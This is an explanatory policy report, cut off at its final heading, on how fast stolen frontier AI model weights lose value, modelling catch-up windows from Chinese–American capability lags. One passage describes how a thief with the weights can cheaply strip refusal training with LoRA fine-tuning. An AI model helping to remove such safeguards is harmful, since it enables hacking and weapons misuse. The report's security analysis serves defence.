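# How quickly stolen frontier AI models lose their strategic value

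## What a stolen model is, and how it can lose value without changing

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Its developer produces the weights through long and expensive training and stores them in a file, so a rival state that copies the file has the model too. The worry about such theft centres on frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability that anyone has reached at a given date. The value of a stolen model is hard to estimate because AI improves so quickly. The copy works as well after two years as it did on the first day, but by then the original developer, and probably several others, will have something better. People who expect AI to take over AI research within a few years think that having the model in the months before better models overtake it could be decisive, while people who expect slower change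 see this as a brief gain.

### What the file contains

Training begins with a network of simple arithmetic steps whose weights are random. The developer's software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the network's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of words. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse dangerous requests. The file holds the final value of each weight but no record of the training that produced it.

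*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, explains why this file matters more than anything else a developer owns. To reproduce the weights honestly, a rival needs the computing power, training data and research that went into them. To use a stolen copy, the rival needs only the model's architecture (the layout of the network) and enough computing power to run it, which is far less than training requires. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Those figures are old, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, puts the cost of leading closed models in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A thief pays none of this and could fit the file, which runs to terabytes, on a few ordinary disks.

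The architecture is not much of an obstacle to a thief. Weights come in tables, with a group of tables for each layer of the network, so a thief can count the groups to learn how deep the network is and measure the tables to learn how wide it is. RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture this way, and added that it is hard to keep secret anyway because an engineer can memorize it. The difficulty of inferring it depends partly on how the developer saved the file. A commenter under Banerjee's post *Why Steal Model Weights?* points out that a bare list of numbers takes some work to interpret, while a file that also stores the program's description of the model reveals the layout almost immediately.

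Banerjee writes that stealing the weights reveals the architecture "but not much else". The training data, the training code, the order and settings of the training runs, and the experiments that failed all stay with the developer. Banerjee allows one exception, which is that if the developer trained the model on its own internal documents, the thief could get trade secrets by asking the model for them. The same commenter doubts that this would work, because current models do not reveal how they were made. The commenter is probably right about models trained the way companies usually have, but that reasoning would not apply to a model trained on its developer's own research notes.

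*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal that governments approve frontier models before training starts, makes a claim that often appears in policy writing, that access to the weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself". This is close to true for someone who wants to use the model, but not for someone who wants to build the next one. A developer that has trained a model also has know-how, meaning the methods and experience that carry over to its successor, and a thief with only the file does not.

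### Theft, publication and distillation

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download and run. *The Hugging Face Hack*, from ORF Middle East, follows the usual definition in calling these models open. "Open-weight" is more exact, since the developer may well keep the data and training methods private. Anyone can legally get, for free, the same kind of thing a thief would have, so RAND saw no point in guarding particular copies of a model once its developer had published it. A stolen closed model carries most of the same risks as an open-weight one, and Bengio and colleagues add that it does so without the precautions a developer can take before deciding to publish.

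Distillation, in which a company trains a new model on another model's answers, is easy to confuse with theft. The company sends the other model a very large number of questions and uses the answers as training material, without ever obtaining the file of weights. It needs a model of its own to start from and the chips to train it, and the result resembles the original in some skills but is not a copy.

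Large-scale distillation is well documented. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by three American agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since late 2024. The companies are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. Moonshot, for example, used answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. The agencies believe distillation considerably shortens development and makes it cheaper. A distiller has to collect more answers whenever a better model appears, and the developer can try to stop it by closing accounts or showing users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

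Such defences may make theft more tempting. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic expected the incentive to steal weights to rise as other ways of extracting a model's abilities close, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is.

### The public record of thefts

Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. RAND did know of one irreversible leak, or arguably two, of a model then near the frontier: a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaked without a break-in, through outsiders to whom the company had already given the model.

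The incidents that came to light in 2026 also fall short of model theft. The most serious involved Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities that the company was offering only to selected organisations. In April, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to the company's models, which gave them access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. According to rud.is, Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors did not reach the weights. They could use the model only while the key worked, whereas someone with a copy could have kept using it indefinitely. In an older case, described in *Closing the AI Security Gap* by the newsletter attacksurfaceai, a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took private information about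 its technology, but not a model.

It is unclear how reassuring this record is. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is enough to stop criminals but not a capable state (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But Anthropic said in its own August report that its defences are not meant to stop state attackers who use novel methods, and that no other frontier developer could stop them either. Neither Mehta's nor Faisal's account of the newspaper's story mentions an actual theft.

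A successful theft might also stay hidden, because copying a file leaves the original in place. Banerjee notes that a developer could recognise its own model if the thief offered it to the public, for instance by training it to give a telltale response to a secret passphrase. A state that ran the copy only on its own machines would avoid that test, and it would have diplomatic reasons to stay silent. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. It also means that nobody outside an intelligence service has been able to observe how fast a stolen frontier model loses its value, so estimates have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how soon rivals independently match a new model.

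### What a state could do with a copy

First, a thief with enough suitable chips can run the model. The developer can monitor customers who use a model over the internet and close their accounts, but it has no such control over someone running a stolen copy.

The thief can also remove the safeguards. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but the abilities behind the refusals are still in the weights. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes how cheaply an attacker can undo that training with methods such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. The model then performs as well as before but no longer refuses. At the time, no developer had found safety training that withstood these methods. A lasting fix is unlikely, according to the paper, because anyone holding the weights can keep trying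 new methods.

An unguarded model could then help with hacking, surveillance or weapons development. Some evidence on hacking comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which covers cases of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic concludes that the main danger is that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources at every stage of an operation. It considers AI inventing new attacks a smaller danger.

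A thief could also use the model to speed up its own AI research. Banerjee imagines that OpenAI has a model in internal use that makes its research five times as fast. A state that stole the model could gain the same speed-up if it had comparable chips and researchers, which it may not have. Banerjee considers this speed-up the main reason to steal an unreleased model, and without it the theft may not be worth much.

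Lastly, the thief could sell the copy to another government. Banerjee guesses a price of $100 million or more but doubts that figure, because a buyer has little reason to pay if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Selling access to the public looks even less promising, since a state with fewer chips could not match the developer's prices.

### Two ways of losing value

Banerjee's doubt about the price concerns obsolescence, in which a thing loses value because something better appears, even though the thing itself hasn't changed. A stolen model does not wear out. If it could write a working attack on a piece of software in March, it can write the same attack in December, although someone may have fixed the software by then. But the other models around it have changed, and it might be compared with either of two.

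A stolen model's value depends on how it compares with two other models. The first is the victim's newest model. This comparison measures how far the thief still trails the developer it robbed, and it matters most where the two meet directly, as when the thief attacks computer systems that the victim's newer model helps to defend. The second is the best model the thief would have had without the theft, which might be one it trained itself, with or without distillation, or an open-weight model from anywhere. This comparison measures what the theft added.

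An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose the stolen model scores 100 on some test of ability, and the thief's own best model scores 80 on the day of the theft. The victim's newest model improves by 5 points a month, and the thief's own improves by 2.

| Months after the theft | Victim's newest model | Stolen model | Thief's best model without the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
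| 0 | 100 | 100 | 80 |
| 6 | 130 | 100 | 92 |
| 10 | 150 | 100 | 100 |

After six months, the copy is still 8 points better than the model the thief would otherwise have had, even though it is 30 points behind the victim's current model and looks badly out of date by that measure. The thief's advantage runs out in the tenth month.

The disagreement can also go the other way. Let the victim stop improving on the day of the theft, and let the thief's own models gain 10 points a month. Two months later the copy is still level with the best the victim has, so on the first comparison it has lost nothing. On the second it has lost everything, because the thief would have reached 100 by then anyway. (The example leaves out that a thief could train the stolen model further, or use it to improve its own models faster. Either would stretch the gain.)

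Both comparisons are harder to make with real models than with invented ones. The victim's newest model may be unavailable to outsiders. In August 2026, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic had an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its strongest model until then, and did not plan to release it. A spy who stole Mythos that month would already have been behind Anthropic, even though Mythos looked from outside like its best model.

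How much a stolen model adds to what the thief could have had anyway can depend on the task. Lawfare describes an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The evaluators found Kimi competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting software flaws. A state that had stolen Opus 4.5 on its release day would thus have lost most of its advantage on the structured tasks within about two months, because anyone could then download Kimi, but it would have kept some of its advantage in finding and exploiting flaws.

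## How many months a theft gains

The catch-up window is the time between a theft and the date when the thief would have had an equally good model anyway. It depends mostly on how far behind the thief was, and surprisingly little on how fast AI is improving.

### The simplest case

Suppose the frontier, meaning the best model anywhere, improves by g points a month on some scale of ability, and a rival follows the same path with a lag of L months. At any moment the rival is where the frontier was L months earlier, so it is gL points behind.

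The rival now steals the leader's newest model, which stands at level F. Its best model jumps from F − gL to F, a gain of gL points. Its engineers continue their own work, which for now the theft neither helps nor disrupts. After t months their own best model stands at F − gL + gt. That equals F when gt = gL, or t = L, so the catch-up window is as long as the lag.

The number of months gained doesn't depend on g, the speed of progress. If the leader and the rival both moved twice as fast, the thief would gain twice as many points and keep them for the same number of months. Contrary to common belief, a stolen model doesn't have to lose its value quickly just because AI moves quickly. Faster progress only widens the gap between the copy and the victim's newest model. The result also holds when progress is uneven, because a rival that repeats the leader's path L months later will still reach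 today's frontier in L months.

Steady progress makes the total advantage easy to calculate. In month t, the copy is g(L − t) points better than the thief's own model. On a graph, this shrinking gap forms a triangle gL points high and L months long, and the total advantage is its area, gL²/2. The unit is the point-month, or one point of advantage held for one month. Because the lag L is squared, halving it cuts the total to a quarter, while halving the rate of progress g only halves the total. Three quarters of the advantage comes in the first L/2 months.

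### Measuring the frontier

Applying the formula requires a scale that can compare models released years apart. Single benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) do this poorly, because a test stops separating models once they all score close to 100%. The research group Epoch AI therefore publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to the group's *Overview*.

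The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. Epoch estimates all these numbers together from the benchmark results, without using release dates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, still found that estimated capability rises in a straight line over time, which is some reason to treat g as constant.

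The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, only the differences between models' scores are meaningful.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Since then the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, or about 1.17 a month. Epoch AI calculated this rate by fitting a line to the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, up to June 2026. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, an earlier Epoch AI analysis, dated the acceleration to April 2024 and estimated a rate of about 8 points a year before it and 15 after.

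If a thief is seven months behind and models improve by 14 points a year, the stolen model starts 8.2 points ahead of the thief's own. The gap shrinks steadily to zero over those seven months, for a total advantage of 28.6 point-months. With a three-month lag, the gap starts at 3.5 points and the total is 5.25 point-months. The longer lag is a little over twice the shorter one but gives more than five times the total advantage.

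At the older pace of 6 points a year, a seven-month lag would also have given a gap of 3.5 points. But the thief would have kept some of that advantage for seven months, for a total of 12.25 point-months.

It is hard to say how much 8.2 points matters in practice, but Epoch's formula gives some idea. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles with a steep slope, a gap of 8.2 points could mean scoring 70% instead of 30%. On WeirdML, which tests machine-learning tasks and has a shallow slope, it could mean 58% instead of 42%. A gap of 3.5 points could mean 59% instead of 41% on ARC-AGI, and 53% instead of 47% on WeirdML. These are the largest differences the formula allows, for models on either side of the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI also noted that when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an independent evaluator, which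 is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. By that rule, a gap of 8.2 points means tasks about three times as long, and 3.5 points about 1.6 times as long.

The smaller gap is close to the smallest the index can detect. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the record holder in June 2026, ran from 159 to 166. Scores may also depend on technical choices in the newer version of the method, which Epoch adopted in November. In *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, Tim H (2026) objects to how this version handles perfect scores, which Epoch must trim to just under 100% before fitting them.

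A stolen model can stop being the best in the world before the window ends. GPT-4 led Epoch's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Between September 2024 and June 2026, a new reasoning model took the record every seven or eight weeks on average. A thief who stole the record holder on its release day could therefore expect a better model to exist somewhere within two months. If the thief was seven months behind, the copy would still be better for another five months than anything the thief could have built.

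### Changing the assumptions

Real thefts will differ from the simple case. The table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the frontier advancing at 14 points a year.

| Assumption | Window, 7-month lag | Total (point-months) | Window, 3-month lag | Total (point-months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple case | 7 months | 28.6 | 3 months | 5.25 |
| Thief steals the model 3 months before release | 10 months | 58.3 | 6 months | 21.0 |
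| Thief needs 2 months to get the copy working | 5 months | 14.6 | 1 month | 0.6 |
| Thief's own models gain 10 points a year | 9.8 months | 40.0 | 4.2 months | 7.4 |
| Thief's own models gain 20 points a year | 4.9 months | 20.0 | 2.1 months | 3.7 |

Outsiders usually measure a lag from one public release to another, but a spy inside a company can steal an unreleased model. Stealing a model three months before release adds three months to the window. For a thief with a three-month lag, this doubles the window and quadruples the total.

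However, the thief may have unreleased models too. If it also uses each new model internally for three months before release, it will reach the stolen model's level three months earlier than its public releases suggest, and the two delays cancel out. The window grows only if the victim holds its models back for longer than the thief does. Outsiders would find this hard to check, particularly when the thief is a state.

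A theft gains less the longer the thief takes to copy the file, move it to its own machines and get it running, because the thief's own engineers are still closing the gap during that time. A two-month delay removes about half of the total advantage when the lag is seven months, and nearly nine tenths when it is three. If the delay is as long as the lag, the theft gains nothing on this measure. The same arithmetic applies if the model is already two months old when it is stolen.

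The simple case also assumes that both sides improve at the same speed. In the earlier invented example, where the victim gained 5 points a month and the thief 2, the thief needed ten months to match the stolen model, although the victim had been at the thief's level only four months before the theft. If the thief's own models gain r points a month, the window is gL/r, which is longer than today's lag if the thief is falling further behind and shorter if the thief is catching up. The earlier result about speed therefore needs a qualification, because faster progress does lengthen the window when only the leader speeds up. The lag measured on the day of the theft is also only a forecast of the window, which is the time the thief will take to catch up from then on.

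A thief can restore its gain by stealing again. Suppose a thief with a seven-month lag copies the victim's newest model every three months. Right after each theft, the thief is 8.2 points above where it would otherwise be. This gain falls to 4.7 points by the next theft and averages 6.4 over the three months. If thefts are k months apart and k is less than the lag L, the average gain is g(L − k/2), where g is the rate of progress in points per month.

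Four such thefts over a year would bring 77 point-months, compared with 28.6 for one theft and 98 for permanent access to the victim's newest model. A thief who can return every few months therefore gets most of the benefit of permanent access. A second theft adds only 7.6 point-months if it comes one month after the first, and it adds the full 28.6 only if the thief waits seven months. A developer that discovers the first theft soon afterwards cannot get the copy back, but it can shut the thief out and so prevent most of the gain from repeated theft.

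### Jumps and lasting effects

Progress since the summer of 2026 has been faster than the trend. GPT-6 Astra set a new ECI record in September (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Its score of 169 was about 3 points above the trend. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 on its release on 9 November, when the trend predicted a record of about 168. That score came five months ahead of the trend and was at the very top of the range in which Epoch expected 90% of outcomes to fall.

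The record rose by 11.5 points between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, twice the trend rate. This rate is likely to be too high because it is measured up to an unusually high score. The change of scoring method also moved scores by about a point on average. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the Fable score "just one data point". If the faster pace lasts and rivals keep up, the totals in the table will roughly double and the windows will stay the same.

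A sudden jump makes the timing of a theft important. Suppose the frontier rises by 6 points overnight, about as far as Fable 5.2 stood above the line, and a thief steals the new model the next morning. A rival that repeats the leader's path will not make the same jump until L months later, so the copy keeps an extra 6 points of advantage for the entire window. With a seven-month lag, this adds 42 point-months to the original 28.6. With a three-month lag, it adds 18 to the original 5.25, which more than quadruples the total. A theft the day before the jump would have gained only the original 28.6 or 5.25 point-months.

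Index scores are also an imperfect guide to what a model is good for. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A government that wanted to replace analysts like Epoch's might gain little from a copy of either top model, even if it scored many points higher than the government's own. A smaller gap could matter a great deal if it spanned a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model can do a new kind of task.

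For any single ability, the thief's head start is the lag minus the time since the leader first had that ability, so a theft gains the full lag only for abilities the newest model has just acquired. Suppose the stolen model is 3.5 points above the level needed to carry out some kind of cyberattack unaided. At the trend rate, the leader passed that level three months ago. A thief with a seven-month lag would have reached it alone in four more months, so the theft gains four months instead of seven.

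Some uses of a stolen model don't require a lead over anyone. In an offline test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, although stronger models existed. In the triangle, a stolen model is worth nothing once the thief has an equally good one of its own. But the copy could still do this kind of work after that, and the thief would keep whatever it had already learned from its targets.

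The simple case also assumes that the stolen model does nothing for the thief's own research. If the copy helps the thief's engineers write code and run experiments, they will reach the stolen level sooner, and their own models may remain better than they would have been without the theft, even long after the window has closed. Suppose the theft puts the thief's own models permanently one month further along. That adds 1.17 points in every later month, or 28 point-months after two years, which is almost as much as the triangle for a seven-month lag. For a thief with a three-month lag, the gain matches the triangle after four and a half months. Whether a copy could bring such a gain depends on how many times faster it makes AI research (its research-speed multiplier) and on whether the thief has enough chips to benefit.

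## How far behind a rival would be without the theft

Nobody can observe what a thief would have built without the theft, so the nearest substitute is the record of Chinese AI companies, which make the best models outside the United States and, as far as anyone knows, have never stolen a frontier model's weights. The time they take to match an American model is roughly the time a theft would save a Chinese thief. Published estimates range from a couple of weeks to more than a year, but much of that variation arises because the estimates use different methods.

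### What evaluators have measured

Between 2023 and December 2025, when the data end, every record holder on the ECI came from the United States. For each day of that period, Epoch AI measured how long it had been since the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model available that day, treating scores within one point as equal. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The gap was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed GPT-4, which had been released 14 months earlier.

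Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones. It found that open-weight models lagged by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons now cover mostly the same models.

The US government does its own testing through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 1 May, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had tested, about eight months behind the American frontier. Its method resembles Epoch AI's and used 16 benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this newer Chinese model, from 16 June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months.

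*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) is the most recent measurement of the lag and found one of the shortest. It used the Progress Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, which was 64 days old. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Earlier releases lagged by 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B), 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) and 95 days (Kimi K3).

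### Why the figures disagree

The estimated gap probably depends most on the choice of tests. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked about as good as American models that were two months old. CAISI used a set of tests it had fixed in advance and found V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The two sets differ in how public their tests are. V4 Pro scored 90% on GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. But on PortBench, a software test that CAISI has never published, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%.

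A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found the same pattern more widely. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model towards a public test and the questions can end up in its training data. However, people who run private tests often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. This can't explain CAISI's eight-month figure, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers it had set up itself and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's own results.

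The estimated lag also depends on the rule for calling a tie. In its 2026 figures, Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as having caught up if, given the noise in the scores, there was at least a 5% chance that it was the better model. This generous rule gives the four-month average. If the open-weight model has to score higher outright, the average becomes six months. The score gap supports the longer figure. It averaged 8 points, and at 14 points a year the frontier takes almost seven months to climb that far.

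The estimated gap also depends on the choice of index. Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, started an argument about whether China had caught up. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), American officials and executives had until then taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks and cited Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as arguing that China had caught up.

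The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, ran the comparison on two indexes. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On a preliminary ECI score it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. More than half of the first index's weight goes to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 was strong. It did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where it was still behind a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. Even two indexes from the same company disagree, since Raschka's 95 days for Kimi K3 also come from Artificial Analysis. (Eleven of those days are the planned wait between the announcement and the publication of the weights.)

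Another blogger, thezvi, judged in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind, with a median guess of six, and added that "the months are denser now". The ECI supports this, since six months at the current rate of 14 points a year produce the same gain as 14 months at the earlier rate of 6.

Percentages are less useful than any of these because a small percentage gap can still mean a long delay. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had shrunk to about 3%, the lowest on record. The 8-point gap on the ECI was only about 5% of the leading model's score, but that percentage is meaningless because Epoch AI chose the scale's zero arbitrarily.

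All these lags start from a release date, because companies rarely disclose when they finished training a model. Even the release date can be ambiguous. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so a lag behind o3 changes by nearly four months depending on which date the analyst uses.

### How long the wait has been

Most published lags are measured back from a Chinese model's release to that of the older American model it has just matched, whereas the catch-up window runs forward from an American model's release until a Chinese model matches it. The two would be equal if both sides improved smoothly at the same speed. But models improve in jumps, and a lag measured on the day of a Chinese release tends to understate the window because it counts only the newest American model matched and ignores older ones that had gone unmatched for longer.

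The forward wait can be worked out for models that a Chinese one has since matched.

| American model | Released | Chinese model that matched it | Available | Wait in months | Scores from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 9.4 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8.4 | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 6.1 | CAISI |
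| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 4.9 | Raschka |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 2.1 | Raschka |

The last two rows show how much luck is involved. Kimi K3.1 Pro caught up with both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on the same day, so a thief would have gained almost five months by stealing Fable 5 when it came out, but only two by stealing Fable 5.1 when it did.

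The GPT-5 row is the most reliable, because CAISI's tests also found that a Chinese model matched GPT-5 in April 2026, although in those tests the model was DeepSeek V4 Pro. The fall from nine months to two is less reliable, because the later rows use a different index, on which Chinese models compare better with American ones. Kimi K3 matched an American model from late April on that index, but its preliminary ECI score of 155.5 was below the 158.2 of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released on 23 April.

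Analysts don't agree on the trend either. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute cites outside data that put open-weight models four to eight months behind closed ones, and describes the gap as narrower than two years before. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since.

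### Models that outsiders cannot use

These figures all compare publicly available models. Epoch AI warns that this may understate the true gap, since leading closed developers don't always release their best models. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that internal models are the real target for theft, particularly those developers use in their own AI research.

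The best-documented case is Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The company's staff had access from 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card (the developer's published report on a model), and selected organisations got it on 7 April, six weeks later. On 9 June the general public got Fable 5, which scaling01 believes is a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview, with a similar ECI score. A thief inside Anthropic in late February would have been three and a half months ahead of ordinary customers, though the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic later described.

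OpenAI released o3 nearly four months after announcing it. It must have had the model for some time before the announcement, though it may also have changed it before release. The evidence from Fable 5.1 is weaker. In mid-July scaling01 presumed that Anthropic had already finished training it, which would mean a delay of at least six weeks before its release on 1 September. Some models may never come out, like the internal one that Anthropic said in August it had no plan to release.

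These cases suggest a delay of six weeks to four months, but they may not be typical. They are known because the companies chose to discuss them, and Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because of its unusual hacking ability. An internal model is also not always far ahead of the best publicly available model. CAISI measured 80% on PortBench for Mythos Preview and 78% for GPT-5.5, which was publicly available from late April.

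For a Chinese thief, the relevant comparison is still with other Chinese models, and Mythos Preview gives a rough test of how long a stolen model would stay ahead of them. In July, scaling01 extended the trend of each leading Chinese developer to estimate when it would reach Mythos Preview's estimated ECI score of 161. Moonshot would reach it on 23 December and Z.ai on 31 December, almost nine months after the April launch. The trend for China as a whole would reach it in March 2027, 11 months after the launch. Counting from February, when staff first had the model, adds six weeks to each interval.

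That forecast may have overestimated the gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by 4 November. If Fable 5 and Mythos Preview are about equal, a thief who took Mythos Preview on 24 February would have gained a little over eight months by this measure, compared with 10 to 12 months in the ECI forecasts.

Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would shorten the window, but there is little evidence on how long they wait. scaling01 thinks American developers test for safety much more thoroughly before release, which could account for about a month of the difference in delay.

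### The free alternative

Most states have no company that could build anything close to a frontier model, but they can download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free. The advantage they gain from a theft is therefore the stolen model's lead over the best open-weight model, even though it would be years ahead of their own models. That advantage lasts until someone publishes the weights of an equally good model. As long as the best Chinese models are open-weight, it lasts about as long for these states as for China, plus the time between a Chinese company finishing a model and publishing it.

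Thieves other than China depend on what Chinese companies decide to publish. On 3 December the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier on Raschka's measure, compared with 93 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot and its Chinese rivals had kept their weights private, China's own position would hardly have changed, but a state that relied on downloads would have been about six months behind instead of three, so a stolen American model would have been worth more to it.

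The lag also varies by skill. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 well below the newest frontier models at hacking, so the recent optimism about the model only partly applies to that skill.

### Distillation is already part of the lag

Chinese companies would probably be further behind if they could not train on the answers of American models. In a September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called this practice, known as distillation, the "critical core" of how the six companies they named develop their models, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The distillation campaigns involved millions of exchanges with versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to MeriTalk. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies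 warn* (2026) reported that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, instead credits the narrowing gap to the developers themselves, and describes a growing group of Chinese companies that can match DeepSeek's advances. Both accounts could be partly right, since distillation still requires a capable model to start from, and the agencies' accusation concerns how companies trained their models, not whether the models are good.

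Nobody has published a good estimate of how many months distillation saves. scaling01 looked for signs of it in the Artificial Analysis index and found that the leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, despite having fewer chips. But scaling01 lists other explanations, including that it is easier to follow than to lead, that Chinese developers may tune their models towards well-known tests, and that the comparison covered only the two fastest-rising Chinese companies. The time between releases also limits how much a developer can gain by distilling any one model. The agencies said Moonshot used answers from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 was announced only 37 days after Fable 5 launched.

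Distillation may also make the lag look shorter than it is. When the White House accused Chinese companies of distillation in April, its science adviser Michael Kratsios said the practice let them release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Kimi K3 partly fits that description. It beat Fable 5 in a public ranking for building web pages but was much weaker at hacking, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

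The catch-up window depends on whether distillation continues. A thief that can keep distilling has a shorter window because its own models improve faster. If American companies manage to stop distillation, the lag should grow, and so should the value of a stolen copy. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names the crackdown on distillation and American export controls as pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A rival also cannot distill a model that it cannot yet query, so stealing an unreleased model gains it time that distillation could not.

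### The window today

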